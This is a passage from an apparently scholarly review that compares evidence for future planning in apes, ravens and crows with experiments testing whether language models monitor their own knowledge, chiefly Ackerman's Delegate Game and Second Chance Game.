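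In 2008 Mathias and Helena Osvath made the task harder by offering apes immediate food as an alternative to a tool they could use later. Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead* reports that they tested two female chimpanzees and one male orangutan at a Swedish zoo. The apes learned to use a hose as a tool, then chose between the food and the hose, which they could later use to get a reward in another room. *Why might animals remember?* notes that they sometimes preferred the hose. The Osvaths took this as evidence of mental time travel and of self-control, meaning that the apes suppressed a current desire for the sake of a later reward. But three apes are a small sample, and an ape could also give up the food because it had come to value the tool more.

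*Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use* describes captive bonobos in semi-natural surroundings, outside such controlled tests. Some arrived at a food device already carrying tools or materials for making them, so bonobos can do this without an experimenter putting them through a choice procedure. The observation doesn't show what they were thinking when they picked the tools up.

### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

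*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) extended the ape experiments to ravens. Ravens cache food, so the researchers chose two tasks unrelated to caching. In one, a raven dropped a stone into an apparatus to release a reward. In the other, it traded a bottle cap to a person for food. The researchers tested five hand-raised birds, four in each task, because one male was afraid of the apparatus, according to Faunalytics' *Ravens Are Better At Planning Than 4-Year-Olds*.

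Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, sets out the procedure in detail. The ravens had at least 8 training trials with the stone and 35 with the bottle cap. They also spent five minutes with the distractor objects and learned that these earned nothing. The tests came in this order:

| Test | Delay before use | Small reward also on offer? | Trials with the stone | Trials with the cap |
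|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic choice | 15 minutes | No | 14 | 36 |
| Self-control | 15 minutes | Yes | 14 | 14 |
| Overnight | 17 hours | No | 6 | 6 |
| Self-control, no delay | None | Yes | 14 | 14 |

A raven choosing at random would pick the right object 25% of the time, or 20% when the tray also held the small reward, a piece of dog kibble. The ravens did much better than this in every condition. They were almost perfect when they could use the object immediately, but chose it less often when they had to give up the kibble and then wait 15 minutes. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens take into account how far away a future event is.

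None of the four experiments meets every requirement for a clean test:

| Experiment | Is the action new? | Longest delay | Does the later need differ from the current one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub-jays (2007) | Caching is natural, but the birds had not cached in these compartments | Overnight | Yes, they had eaten and would be hungry |
| Bonobos and orangutans (2006) | Using the tool was trained, saving it was not | 14 hours | No |
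| Chimpanzees and orangutan (2008) | Using the tool was trained | Until the apes reached another room | No |
| Ravens (2017) | Using the stone or cap was trained | 17 hours | No |

The last column matters because an ape that likes fruit when it picks up a tool will also like fruit an hour later. So the tool experiments provide no evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, even if the apes and ravens were planning.

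### When the tool itself becomes rewarding

In 2017 Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that the ravens had already used the tools to get food before the tests began. A raven choosing between a stone that had repeatedly led to food and three useless objects may have just liked the stone best. It would then have kept the stone, or picked it up again after the delay, and used it as it had learned to, passing the spoon test without thinking about the future.

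A 2018 study of children supports this objection. Children saw a problem and later chose between two objects they valued highly, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at chance, although they could remember which problem they had seen. If they had valued only the object that solved the problem, they would presumably have picked it and appeared to be planning.

Lind tested whether learned value could explain the whole pattern of results. He simulated 500 animals in each of the two experiments, with the same learning rules throughout. For every action in every situation, the simulated animal stores a value v, the estimated worth of doing that thing there. It also stores a value w for the situation itself. After each step it adjusts both:

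v changes by 0.2 × (u + w′ − v)

w changes by 0.2 × (u + w′ − w)

Here u is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as 6 for the good food and 0 for a person holding out a hand, and w′ is the value the animal has learned to attach to it. The chance that the animal chooses an action is proportional to e raised to the power of that action's v.

Suppose a raven takes a bottle cap, then faces a person, hands over the cap and gets food. On the first trial, taking the cap gains no value, because facing a person has no value yet. The food then raises the value of facing a person from 0 to 1.2. On the second trial, taking the cap gains some value too, because it leads to a situation with a value of 1.2. Over repeated trials, value spreads backwards from the food to the cap. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and animal trainers rely on it when they teach a rabbit to work for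 the sound of a clicker.

The table shows how quickly this happens. The figures come from Lind's equations, leaving out the small penalty he assigned to each action. They apply to a raven that has handled each of three distractors five times without reward and has learned that the kibble is worth 2.

| Training trials with the cap | Value of taking the cap | Chooses the cap over the distractors | Chooses the cap when kibble is also on offer |
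|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 62% | 37% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 92% | 80% |
| 35 | 6.0 | 99% | 97% |

After 35 trials, the number the real ravens had, the simulated bird almost always leaves the kibble. The cap is worth three times as much to it, so it has no temptation to resist. Lind points out that a raven does not forget overnight how to trade tokens. These values are long-term memories, so the delay makes little difference.

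Without the second equation, the value of taking the cap falls towards zero because food does not follow immediately, and the simulated raven becomes about seven times as likely to take the kibble as the cap. An experimenter who considers only this simpler form of associative learning will conclude that associative learning cannot explain the results, and Lind believes this has often happened.

The full model reproduced several differences within and between the studies. Simulated ravens did better than simulated apes because they had practised more and had learned that the distractors were useless. Like the real ravens, they also did worse with a delay than without one. Kabadayi and Osvath had attributed this difference to a sense of temporal distance, whereas Lind attributes it to every correct choice leading directly to food when there was no delay. Shore crabs and bluegill sunfish also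 show this kind of self-control, passing up poor prey when better prey is plentiful.

Lind's model fit Mulcahy and Call's control experiment worst, with the simulated apes bringing the hook more often than the real ones. Lind argues that the control differed from the other experiments because the apes never used the hook to get food, which gave them less opportunity to connect the two, and because a long time passed between picking it up and finding the reward. Two of the apes never attempted the problem. These doubts about the control are reasonable, but the mismatch still does not support his model.

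*Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008) also raises a problem for the learned-value account. It reports that no chimpanzee saved a token to exchange for food later, although three passed a tool task like Mulcahy and Call's. The chimpanzees had trained extensively with the token, so on that account it should have become valuable to them. In *Great apes can defer exchange*, Osvath and Persson (2013) repeated the exchange task with chimpanzees and orangutans and found that they could pass it. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out associative learning, because the apes were trained on the token. The earlier failure may therefore have been due more to procedure than to planning or learned value.

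In a 2018 reply to Redshaw and his co-authors, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal cannot currently perceive, in an area where it has no inborn predisposition. The ravens' behaviour fits this definition, but so does that of Lind's simulated ravens, which cannot imagine anything. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether "planning" means a kind of behaviour or a particular process that produces it. Lind claims only that nobody can rule out associative learning in these two studies. He leaves out the scrub-jay experiments because his model does not represent hunger or any other change in motivation.

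### Crows that needed a different tool each time

If an animal chooses the tool it values most, it should choose the same tool whatever problem lies ahead. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) tested this by making each tool the right choice on some trials and a distractor on others. They registered their methods in advance, and their team included Clayton, who had worked on the scrub-jay experiments.

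The crows first learned to use three tools, each with its own apparatus: a stick to push meat out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook to operate a food dispenser. In the experiment, a crow saw one baited apparatus for a minute and then moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later, it could take one object from a set containing the three tools, a ball and a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the apparatus.

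The researchers taught the crows this sequence with the tube, so that the stick had most recently earned them food. They then alternated between the platform and the dispenser for ten trials. A crow that chose by learned value should have kept taking the stick. Of the nine crows that started training, four reached this test, and three of them chose well:

| Crow | Correct choices out of 10 |
|---|---|
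| Neptune | 9 |
| Triton | 7 |
| Uranus | 7 |
| Saturn | 3 |

Guessing among five objects would give 2 correct choices on average. The crows never chose the ball or the apple, so Boeckle and colleagues repeated the analysis as if there were only three objects, and the same three birds were still above chance. A crow that ignored the stick and guessed between the stone and the hook would get 7 or more right about 17% of the time, and 9 or more about 1% of the time. By this stricter standard, only Neptune's score is convincing on its own, although there is no particular reason to think the crows did this.

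Lind's model cannot produce these results as it stands, because his simulated animals respond only to what is in front of them, and the tray held the same objects on both kinds of trial. An associative theorist would have to add a memory of the apparatus. Each crow had learned to use the stone with the platform and the hook with the dispenser, so remembering the platform might have been enough to make the stone attractive. The crow would then be using memory, much as Hampton's monkeys did when they matched a picture to one they had seen earlier, and would need no expectation about the next ten minutes.

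The training included a condition in which the tube held only apple and the tray held meat, but this condition does not rule that out. The crows learned to leave the stick and take the meat, but they could see the meat on the tray, so they could have followed the rule "take meat if there is any, and otherwise take the stick".

Boeckle and colleagues consider an associative explanation unlikely but do not exclude it. They suggest a control in which the experimenter shows the crow the apparatus, then removes or destroys it while the crow watches. A crow that expects to use the apparatus should now take the apple, while a crow that only associates the platform with the stone should still take the stone. Without this control, the experiment shows that at least some crows choose tools for a specific problem, which learned value alone can't explain, but it doesn't show that they imagine solving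 the problem.

### Do planning tests measure metacognition?

Most of this literature is not about metacognition. *Why might animals remember?* and *Episodic memory in animals?* both address whether animals can represent a time other than the present. The first discusses the tool experiments as evidence of future-oriented cognition, and the second connects the scrub-jay experiment with the idea that remembering past episodes helps an animal prepare for later ones.

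To pass the breakfast test by planning, a scrub-jay has to expect that one compartment will have no food and that it will be hungry there. Only the second expectation is about the jay itself, and it concerns the bird's appetite, not what it knows. A jay that remembered the compartments badly would hide its food in the wrong one, and the procedure gives it no way to indicate that it is unsure. The experiment does not meet the third of Hampton's four criteria for metacognition, which requires a secondary behaviour such as declining.

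The same is true of the tool tasks. Imagine two ravens that both know a stone will be useful in 15 minutes, but only one can tell how reliable its memory is. Both will take the stone and get the same score. Their scores would differ only if the raven that can judge its memory could act on its doubt, for example by going back to look at the apparatus before it chose.

Planning might still involve a kind of self-knowledge, because an ape that saves a tool may anticipate what it will do with it. But the ape could base that prediction on its past behaviour, without looking inward. If it has always put the tube into the apparatus, both the ape and its keeper can expect it to do so again. In opt-out terms, the ape's past behaviour is a public cue. Predicting one's own behaviour is evidence of self-monitoring only if the subject does it better than an observer with the same record could. The Second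 Chance Game, in which a language model has to anticipate its own answer, has the same difficulty.

Opt-out tests can also involve choosing for the future, as when Hampton's monkeys decided whether to take a memory test moments before they saw it. A planning task could include the same decision over a longer delay. In the evening, an ape could choose between a tool for a difficult problem it has only partly learned and a token it can exchange for a smaller but certain reward. The next morning, some apes would have to attempt the problem regardless of their choice. If those that had picked the tool solved it more often than those that had picked the token, and the problem's difficulty did not explain the difference, their choices would have reflected some estimate of their own ability. The right choice in the four planning experiments never depended on such an estimate, because the animals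 had already learned to use the tools and tokens, and the jays only had to hide food.

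## The Delegate Game: language models that can pass a question to a teammate

Researchers could measure a language model's confidence several years before they had a test that required the model to act on it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions and compared the probability of each answer letter with how often that answer was correct. The largest models were well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the answers with a probability of 70% were right. The probabilities therefore contain information about correctness, but a model could produce them without using that information, because nothing it did in this test depended on their accuracy. To find out whether a model uses the information, an experimenter has to offer it a choice in which using it leads to a better result.

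Ackerman built this kind of choice into the Delegate Game, in which a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate. He released the experiment in September 2025, revised it in January 2026, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR that year.

### How the game works

The game has three stages:

1. The model takes the baseline test, and Ackerman records its answers and, where available, its token probabilities.
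2. The model then sees a history of 50 questions from the same set. For each one, the prompt shows the model's own baseline answer without marking it, and shows whether the teammate was right without giving the teammate's answer.
3. The model sees a new question and either answers it or delegates it. Its instructions are to get as many questions right as possible for the team.

The teammate is fictional, and Ackerman sets its accuracy and writes its record into the prompt. In the standard version, the model is not told which of its own answers were right, so it cannot use its past results to decide which questions to pass.

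The model can use the record to judge how good the teammate is, and Ackerman hoped it would also discourage models from delegating whatever people usually find hard. The record gives the model a different indication of what is difficult, so the model may rely less on what it learned about difficulty from text.

Ackerman used two existing question sets and made a new version of each:

| | Multiple choice | Short answer |
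|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (447 questions) | GPQA | GPSA |
| Facts on many topics (500 questions) | SimpleMC | SimpleQA |

The original datasets were GPQA and SimpleQA. They differ in both subject and format, so a difference in results between these two alone would have been hard to interpret. GPQA is multiple-choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer, while SimpleQA requires it to produce a short answer itself.

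The models' average accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on multiple choice and from 9% to 42% on short answers, so every model made many errors that it could try to avoid by delegating. In the baseline test, models sometimes responded to a short-answer question by saying they did not know. Ackerman excluded these refusals from the analysis and did not count them as evidence of self-knowledge.

### When to delegate

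The team earns one point for a correct answer, whether the model or its teammate gives it, and loses none for an error. In the payoff rule from the first section, R is therefore 1, L is 0, and the sure reward s becomes the teammate's accuracy, because that is the average number of points a delegated question earns. The threshold is then (s + 0) / (1 + 0) = s, so a model should delegate if its own chance of being right is lower than the teammate's accuracy.

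Suppose a model knows 40 of 100 questions and gets 90% of those right. It guesses on the other 60 and gets 25% right. Its teammate is right half the time on every kind of question.

| Strategy | Model's correct answers | Teammate's correct answers | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| Delegate everything | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Delegate 60 at random | 20.4 | 30 | 50.4 |
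| Delegate the 60 guesses | 36 | 30 | 66 |

Delegating helps this team only if the model picks the right questions. The teammate must also be of middling ability for the model's self-knowledge to affect the best policy. If the teammate were right 20% of the time, the model should answer every question itself, even when it would be guessing. If the teammate were right 95% of the time, the model should delegate every question, even those it could answer.

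### Separating doubt from visible difficulty

Ackerman's main measure is the correlation between whether a model answers a question itself in the game and whether it got that question right at baseline. A model could produce this correlation using only public cues, like the clock-watcher in the first section. For example, it might delegate all the long questions and also tend to get long questions wrong.

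Partial correlation addresses this by measuring the relationship that is left after removing what a third variable predicts about both of the others. Call the choice to delegate D, a wrong answer at baseline W, and question length C. With a single cue, the formula is

r(D,W without C) = (r(D,W) − r(D,C) × r(W,C)) / √((1 − r(D,C)²) × (1 − r(W,C)²)).

Suppose delegating correlates with failure at 0.30 and with length at 0.5, and length correlates with failure at 0.4. The partial correlation between delegating and failure, controlling for length, is (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.75 × 0.84), or about 0.13, so length accounted for more than half of the original relationship. If the two correlations with length were 0.6 and 0.5, the partial correlation would be zero, and the model's choices would not help predict its failures once length was known.

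Ackerman controlled for several cues at once:

- the subject of the question, and its difficulty as rated by people (for the science questions)
- the topic and the type of answer, such as a number or a person (for the factual questions)
- the length of the question and its share of characters that are not letters
- the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right, for models with available token probabilities.

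The last control deals with a problem that Kadavath and colleagues had met earlier. They trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. They collected 30 answers to each question and trained the model on the proportion that were right. On trivia, their largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86, which means that a randomly chosen question the model could answer had an 86% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen one it couldn't. Guessing would give 50%. But they acknowledged that the model might have learned how hard questions are in general, which is a public cue, rather than what it knows itself.

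One test of this compared two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. A sense of general difficulty should have predicted both models' success equally well, so this is some evidence of a private cue, though the advantage was small. The same comparison in the Delegate Game would show whether a model's choices follow its own errors more closely than a similar model's errors.

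Statistical controls can only remove the effects of cues the researcher has measured, as Ackerman acknowledges. A model might delegate questions that contain rare names, and none of his variables would fully capture that. The controls may also remove too much. If a model's estimate of what other people know depends partly on its own doubt, controlling for that estimate also removes some real monitoring. The partial correlations could therefore be too high or too low.

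### What the models did

Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between baseline correctness and the choice to answer was about 0.3. Many correlations were statistically significant, but few models had significant correlations on all four sets. Newer models generally did better. This trend was significant on three sets and narrowly missed significance on SimpleMC.

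The correlations were no higher for facts than for science problems. That is surprising if models resemble people, who can often tell immediately whether they know a fact but may have to work on a problem before knowing whether they will solve it. Ackerman expects people to show this difference in the game, but he has not yet tested them.

Baseline correctness is a crude measure of what a model knows, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. The models' own probabilities also predicted correctness only moderately, with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75. A model's decisions to answer or delegate could therefore follow its internal confidence closely and still correlate weakly with correctness.

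Entropy avoids this problem because its correlation with delegating measures how much the model used its signal, whether or not that signal was accurate. After the same controls, most models with available token probabilities delegated high-entropy questions significantly more often on both multiple-choice sets. The best model's partial correlation was nearly 0.5, and newer models again did better.

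Models that reasoned in writing before answering did worse on this measure. By the time they answered, they had usually put almost all their probability on one option, so their entropy hardly varied between questions and could not correlate strongly with anything. Their lower scores may therefore not reflect a failure of monitoring.

The baseline test is less reliable than it seems. When models chose to answer a question, their answer differed from their baseline answer nearly 30% of the time, although only the surrounding text had changed. If a model was right at baseline but unsure during the game, delegating would look like a mistake. When Ackerman left out the changed answers, the advantage of newer models shrank but did not disappear.

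Public cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the private measures did. Nearly 30% of the significant cues were misleading because they were associated with better baseline performance, so the models were delegating kinds of questions they were relatively good at. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them. Ackerman attributes this to models partly imitating how someone would be expected to respond to a question that looks hard.

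The models' explanations of their choices were no more reliable. When the prompt didn't restrict it to a single letter, Claude Opus 4.1 often gave reasons. It estimated the teammate's accuracy at 36–38%, close to the true 40%, but put its own score at 22% in one reply and 64% in others, although the prompt didn't show which of its answers were right. In another reply it wrote that it lacked confident knowledge of the topic, then chose to answer because it thought the two scores were equal.

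### From correlation to team score

A team with good monitoring should do better than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, scoring 5.4 percentage points above its better member on GPQA and 8.6 points above on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team scored well below its better member.

This result is compatible with the correlations, although it sounds much worse. The table shows a model that gets 51 of 100 questions right at baseline, as in the earlier example, and delegates half of the 100. It assumes that the model's answers stay the same and that the teammate has the same chance of being right on every question.

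| Correlation between answering and being right | Correct among the 50 it answers | Team total with a 50% teammate | Team total with a 70% teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 53 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 58 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 63 | 73 |

With a correlation of 0.3 and a teammate that answers 50% of questions correctly, the team scores 7 points higher than its better member, about the same margin as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team. With the same correlation and a teammate that answers 70% correctly, the team scores 2 points lower than it would by delegating every question.

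The model with the better teammate is delegating too little. If it delegated 80 questions at the same correlation, it would get about 16 of the remaining 20 right and the teammate would get 56 of the 80, for a total of 72. The team would then pass the test, even though the model's monitoring would be no better. The team score therefore depends on how many questions a model delegates as well as which ones.

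In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, eight of eleven models were more accurate on the GPQA questions they answered in the game than they had been on the whole set at baseline. Only two were on SimpleQA. Problems other than an inability to judge their memory for facts explain the models' failures. GPT-4o answered too many questions, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too many. DeepSeek's model changed too many right answers to wrong ones between the baseline and the game, and Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both did this and delegated too much. When the report instead correlated each model's choices with its baseline answers, most models showed significant monitoring on all four question sets, and the differences between sets were much smaller.

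### Models that would rather answer

Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was better, so they were taking its record into account. Yet some rarely delegated even when that record was perfect, which leaves a model no reason to answer any question itself, however confident it is.

To measure this bias, Ackerman multiplied the proportion of questions a model answered after failing them at baseline by the teammate's accuracy. He then subtracted the proportion it delegated after getting them right at baseline, multiplied by the teammate's error rate. If these proportions are 30% and 10% and the teammate is 70% accurate, the score is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.18. A positive score means that the model answers too readily. However, a model that is confidently wrong looks unwilling to delegate even if it follows its confidence exactly. Ackerman therefore also compared the model's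 probability for its top answer with the teammate's accuracy where token probabilities were available.

The bias differed between developers. Ackerman compared four OpenAI models on two kinds of question in two formats, and in 15 of the 16 cases the model was significantly biased towards answering. GPT-5 had the strongest bias, which may explain why it did worse than its general ability would suggest. xAI's Grok 3 was instead biased towards delegating. In one reply it delegated to a teammate that had got 5 of 50 questions right, and added the answer it would otherwise have given. At baseline it had given that answer a probability of about 62%. Unless that confidence was badly misplaced, answering would have given it a much better chance of getting the question right.

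Ackerman suspects post-training here too, which would fit a pattern shared by several models from one company. But a company's models may also have similar initial training, so the pattern alone does not show that post-training is the cause.

Kadavath and colleagues used models without post-training in most of their experiments. The models still avoided the option "none of the above" when the researchers substituted it for one of the answers, and showing them more examples did not help. Some reluctance of this kind can therefore exist before post-training, although "none of the above" is a claim about the options and not a way to decline the question.

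The other result concerns post-trained models that appeared badly calibrated. Flattening all their probabilities with one fixed setting largely corrected this on three different tests. This correction never changes which answer is most probable, so post-training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. Similarly, a model could be far too willing to answer and still have a usable sense of which questions it is likely to get wrong.

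### Three variants of the game

To check whether the game was worth its added complexity, Ackerman also asked models to rate their chance of getting each question right, from below 5% to above 90%. These ratings generally followed public cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than choices in the game did, so the two methods are not interchangeable. The comparison also supports the suspicion that models describe their confidence partly by judging how hard a question looks.

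The Pass Game removed the teammate. A model could pass and score nothing, or answer and gain a point if right or lose one if wrong. With R = 1, L = 1 and s = 0, it should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The results were broadly similar, so the evidence of monitoring does not depend on having a teammate to assess. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* also reports that models' tendencies to decline too often or too rarely were much the same without a teammate. Those tendencies are therefore unlikely to have come from misjudging the teammate.

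The models' estimates of how difficult a question would be for college-educated people predicted their choices better in the Pass Game than in the Delegate Game. The AUROC was 0.07 higher, a significant difference. Choices in the Delegate Game followed entropy slightly more closely, but that difference narrowly missed significance. The teammate's record therefore seems to reduce the use of public cues, as Ackerman intended, but only modestly.

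In the standard multiple-choice game, the letter for delegating competes with the answer letters to be the model's next output. A third variant, the decision-only version, was designed to avoid this response competition. The model first stated whether it would answer or delegate. If it chose to answer, it then saw the question again and answered it.

Ackerman ran this version on some of the models that had done well in the main game. Their choices generally still correlated with baseline entropy after the controls, but less strongly. He suggests that the awkward two-step format may have confused them. The weaker correlation could also mean that competition between letters contributed to the original result, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation mostly remained. The decision-only version also doesn't rule out earlier competition, in which a weak tendency towards every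 answer might lead the model to delegate before it writes anything.

### Models from 2026

The 17 models date from 2024 and 2025. The latest are Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, both from August 2025. The newer models in this group did better, but that trend may not have continued in models released since. Ackerman's conference poster lists testing new models as future work.

The closest test of 2026 models uses a different game. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The model reads a story in which it is one of several players in a room, where people move objects between containers and come and go. It then learns that it will have to name what is in one container. A correct answer earns a point, but the model loses half a point if it asks its teammate first. If the model was in the room until the end, it knows the answer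 and should not ask. If it left while others stayed, the contents may have changed, and Ackerman counts asking as correct.

No model did notably better than the 50% expected by chance at judging its own knowledge when it had to choose without writing out any reasoning, and newer models did no better than older ones. Newer models were better at judging what the teammate knew, and the most recent matched the ten people Ackerman tested. When they could reason in writing, several recent models also reached human level at judging their own knowledge.

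The payoffs are one possible explanation for the failures. Asking guarantees a point but deducts half a point, so it is worthwhile only if the model estimates its chance of being right without help at less than 50%. A model that saw an apple in a box could reasonably infer that the apple is probably still there, and answer without asking.

Two controls make this an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, including a reminder that things can happen while the model is out of the room. With the same payoffs, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 50% correct to 100%. In the other, he kept the story and asked whether the model knew for certain what the container held. Opus 4.6 was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 98% when the question was about its teammate. It had trouble recognising from the story that its own information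 might be out of date.

This task tests a different kind of self-knowledge from the Delegate Game. Everything the model needs is in the story, so another reader could work out just as well whether the model knows the answer. The model doesn't have to judge how well it has learned anything, and its failure here doesn't show how well it would delegate. Rerunning the Delegate Game would test that, but it might need harder questions, because a model that gets nearly everything right at baseline makes too few errors to show whether it delegates the questions it would get wrong.

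## The Second Chance Game: language models that must avoid an answer they cannot see

The Delegate Game tests whether a model can tell that it knows an answer. Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether the model can tell which answer it would give. People can tell that they know an answer without being able to tell what it is, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue.

Ackerman compares the game to retaking a test so long after the first attempt that you have forgotten your answers. You have a marking sheet that shows only which questions you got right. A good strategy is to notice which answer comes to mind for each question and pick a different one if you got that question wrong the first time.

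The game works in a similar way:

1. The model answers a question in the baseline test.
2. In a new conversation, it sees the same question again, with its earlier answer blanked out.
3. The prompt states that the earlier answer was incorrect and tells the model to choose a different one.

The statement in step 3 is often false, because the prompt includes it whether or not the model's first answer was right. The model has no memory of the first conversation, so it can reliably avoid its earlier answer only by working out what that answer would have been.

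### Scoring a changed answer

As in the Delegate Game, different wording around a question is sometimes enough to change a model's answer. To measure this, Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the prompt says that the earlier response was lost in transmission and asks the model to choose again. The normalized change rate compares the two versions:

(game rate − neutral rate) / (100 − neutral rate)

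If a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 60% in the game, its score is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5, because it made half of the extra changes that were possible. A score of 1 means the model changed every answer in the game, and a score of 0 means being told it was wrong made no difference.

Newer and larger models generally scored higher, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have. A model that ignored the question and picked one of four options at random would change its answer 75% of the time. With the same neutral rate of 20%, it would score 0.69, higher than any real model. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a model worked out its earlier answer.

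### Three other ways to change an answer

Ackerman considered three strategies that would raise the change rate without any self-prediction, and looked for signs of each in the multiple-choice results.

The first is choosing at random, which would put a model at chance on the questions it had got wrong at baseline. Every model with a raised change rate scored above chance on these questions.

The second is to choose an option that looks implausible, because the model is unlikely to have picked it before. A model that did this would rarely switch to the option it had ranked second at baseline. Most models switched to their second choice more than a third of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, but a few did not.

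The third is adding noise, which means making the choice more erratic so that the answer changes more often. This should raise the entropy of the model's answers above its baseline level. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* gives figures for four models on the last two tests:

| Model | Switched to second choice (science) | Switched to second choice (facts) | Change in entropy (science) | Change in entropy (facts) |
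|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 71% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 73% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Grok 3 | 71% | 61% | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 61% | +0.19 | +0.30 |

In Ackerman's final analysis, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models to pass every test on both multiple-choice sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite passed on the science questions when it answered without written reasoning. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 passed everything except the entropy test. All three models that passed on both sets come from OpenAI, and Ackerman again suspects that post-training is the reason. However, the analysis requires token probabilities, which GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 do not provide, so other models may have the same ability.

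The entropy test is also less decisive than the other two, because a model that predicts itself perfectly can fail it. Suppose a model gives one option 70% and the other three 10% each, an entropy of 1.36 bits. If it correctly identifies the first option as its original choice and rules it out, the three remaining options are equally likely and entropy rises to 1.58 bits. If its top two options had instead been at 50% and 40%, ruling out the first would have lowered entropy. Ackerman accepts that higher entropy does not contradict self-modelling, so the results for Grok 3 and Qwen 3 are better read as unresolved than as failures.

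### Why uncertain models changed more often

If a person were predicting her own answers, she would find the game easiest on questions where one answer clearly came to mind, because she would know what to avoid. If several answers seemed equally likely, she might avoid the wrong one and repeat her earlier choice by accident. Even then, she would change her answer about 75% of the time on a four-choice question. All the models showed the opposite pattern, in that they were more likely to change their answers the higher their entropy was at baseline.

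One possible explanation is that the model correctly predicts its earlier answer but still rates it as the most likely to be right. Suppose it assigns option A a 97% probability of being correct and treats the prompt's verdicts as 90% reliable. Being told that A is wrong lowers that probability only to 78%, so A is still its best answer. A model that started at 50% would drop to 10% and switch. Both models have predicted their earlier answer correctly, but only the second gets credit for it. A model that obeyed the prompt's instruction to give a different answer would switch in both cases, but the game is not supposed to measure obedience.

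Some evidence suggests that models hold on to answers they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider after advice from a fictional second model. Gemma changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". It never changed a visible answer when the adviser agreed or gave no opinion, so its rate of change when the adviser disagreed works out at about 39%. Gemma didn't need to predict anything to keep a visible answer.

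The wording of the Second Chance Game also matters slightly. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a more insistent instruction to change raised the change rate by 3.0 percentage points on the science questions and 4.4 points on the factual ones. Running the game with the earlier answer visible would separate unwillingness from inability better than more insistent wording does. If a model changed 70% of the answers it could see and 60% of those it could not, unwillingness would explain most of its failures to change the hidden answers.

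Unwillingness may also help to explain why the two games rank models differently. GPT-4.1 did poorly for its ability in the early Delegate Game results but passed every test in the Second Chance Game. Grok 3 showed significant monitoring on all four question sets in those Delegate Game results but did not raise its change rate on short-answer questions in the Second Chance Game. Ackerman concludes that judging one's confidence and anticipating one's answer are separate skills. But when Grok 3 delegated factual questions in the Delegate Game, it sometimes added answers anyway, and these often matched its baseline answers. It could therefore produce the answer when it did not have to avoid it, so its failure in the Second Chance Game looks more like a failure of control than of monitoring.

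### Suppressing an answer without predicting it

The models that passed may have used a simpler process than self-prediction. Suppose a model that is told it was wrong lowers the probability of whichever option is currently most probable, for instance by dividing it by four. The table shows two questions on which option A is most probable before this change.

| | A before the penalty | A after the penalty | Best alternative | Answer given |
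|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident model | 97% | 24% | 1% | A again |
| Uncertain model | 50% | 12.5% | 30% | The second choice |

This model changes its answer more often when it is uncertain, and it switches to its second choice, as the real models did. It only has to act on the answer it is about to give, which is usually the same as its baseline answer because the question is the same. It does not need to represent its earlier answer, or even that it gave one.

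Whether this counts as self-modelling depends on how the term is defined. The definition of metacognition in the first section requires something in the model to register which answer is leading and use that information to control the output, so suppression could qualify. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two stricter conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The task must not be solvable from the input alone, which they call privileged access, and the model must represent its own internal states as such, not merely use them.

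They illustrate the second condition with sentiment analysis. A model that labels a film review as positive relies on its internal states, as all its computation does, but nobody would say it is introspecting. By the same reasoning, a model can use its leading answer to choose another one without representing the first as its own. This is close to Perner's distinction between being uncertain and knowing that one is uncertain, which the Second Chance Game cannot test any better than the opt-out tests could.

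An experimenter could at least tell suppression from self-prediction by making the model's current answer differ from its earlier one. A model that suppresses its current answer would then avoid that answer instead of the earlier one.

### Asking models to predict themselves

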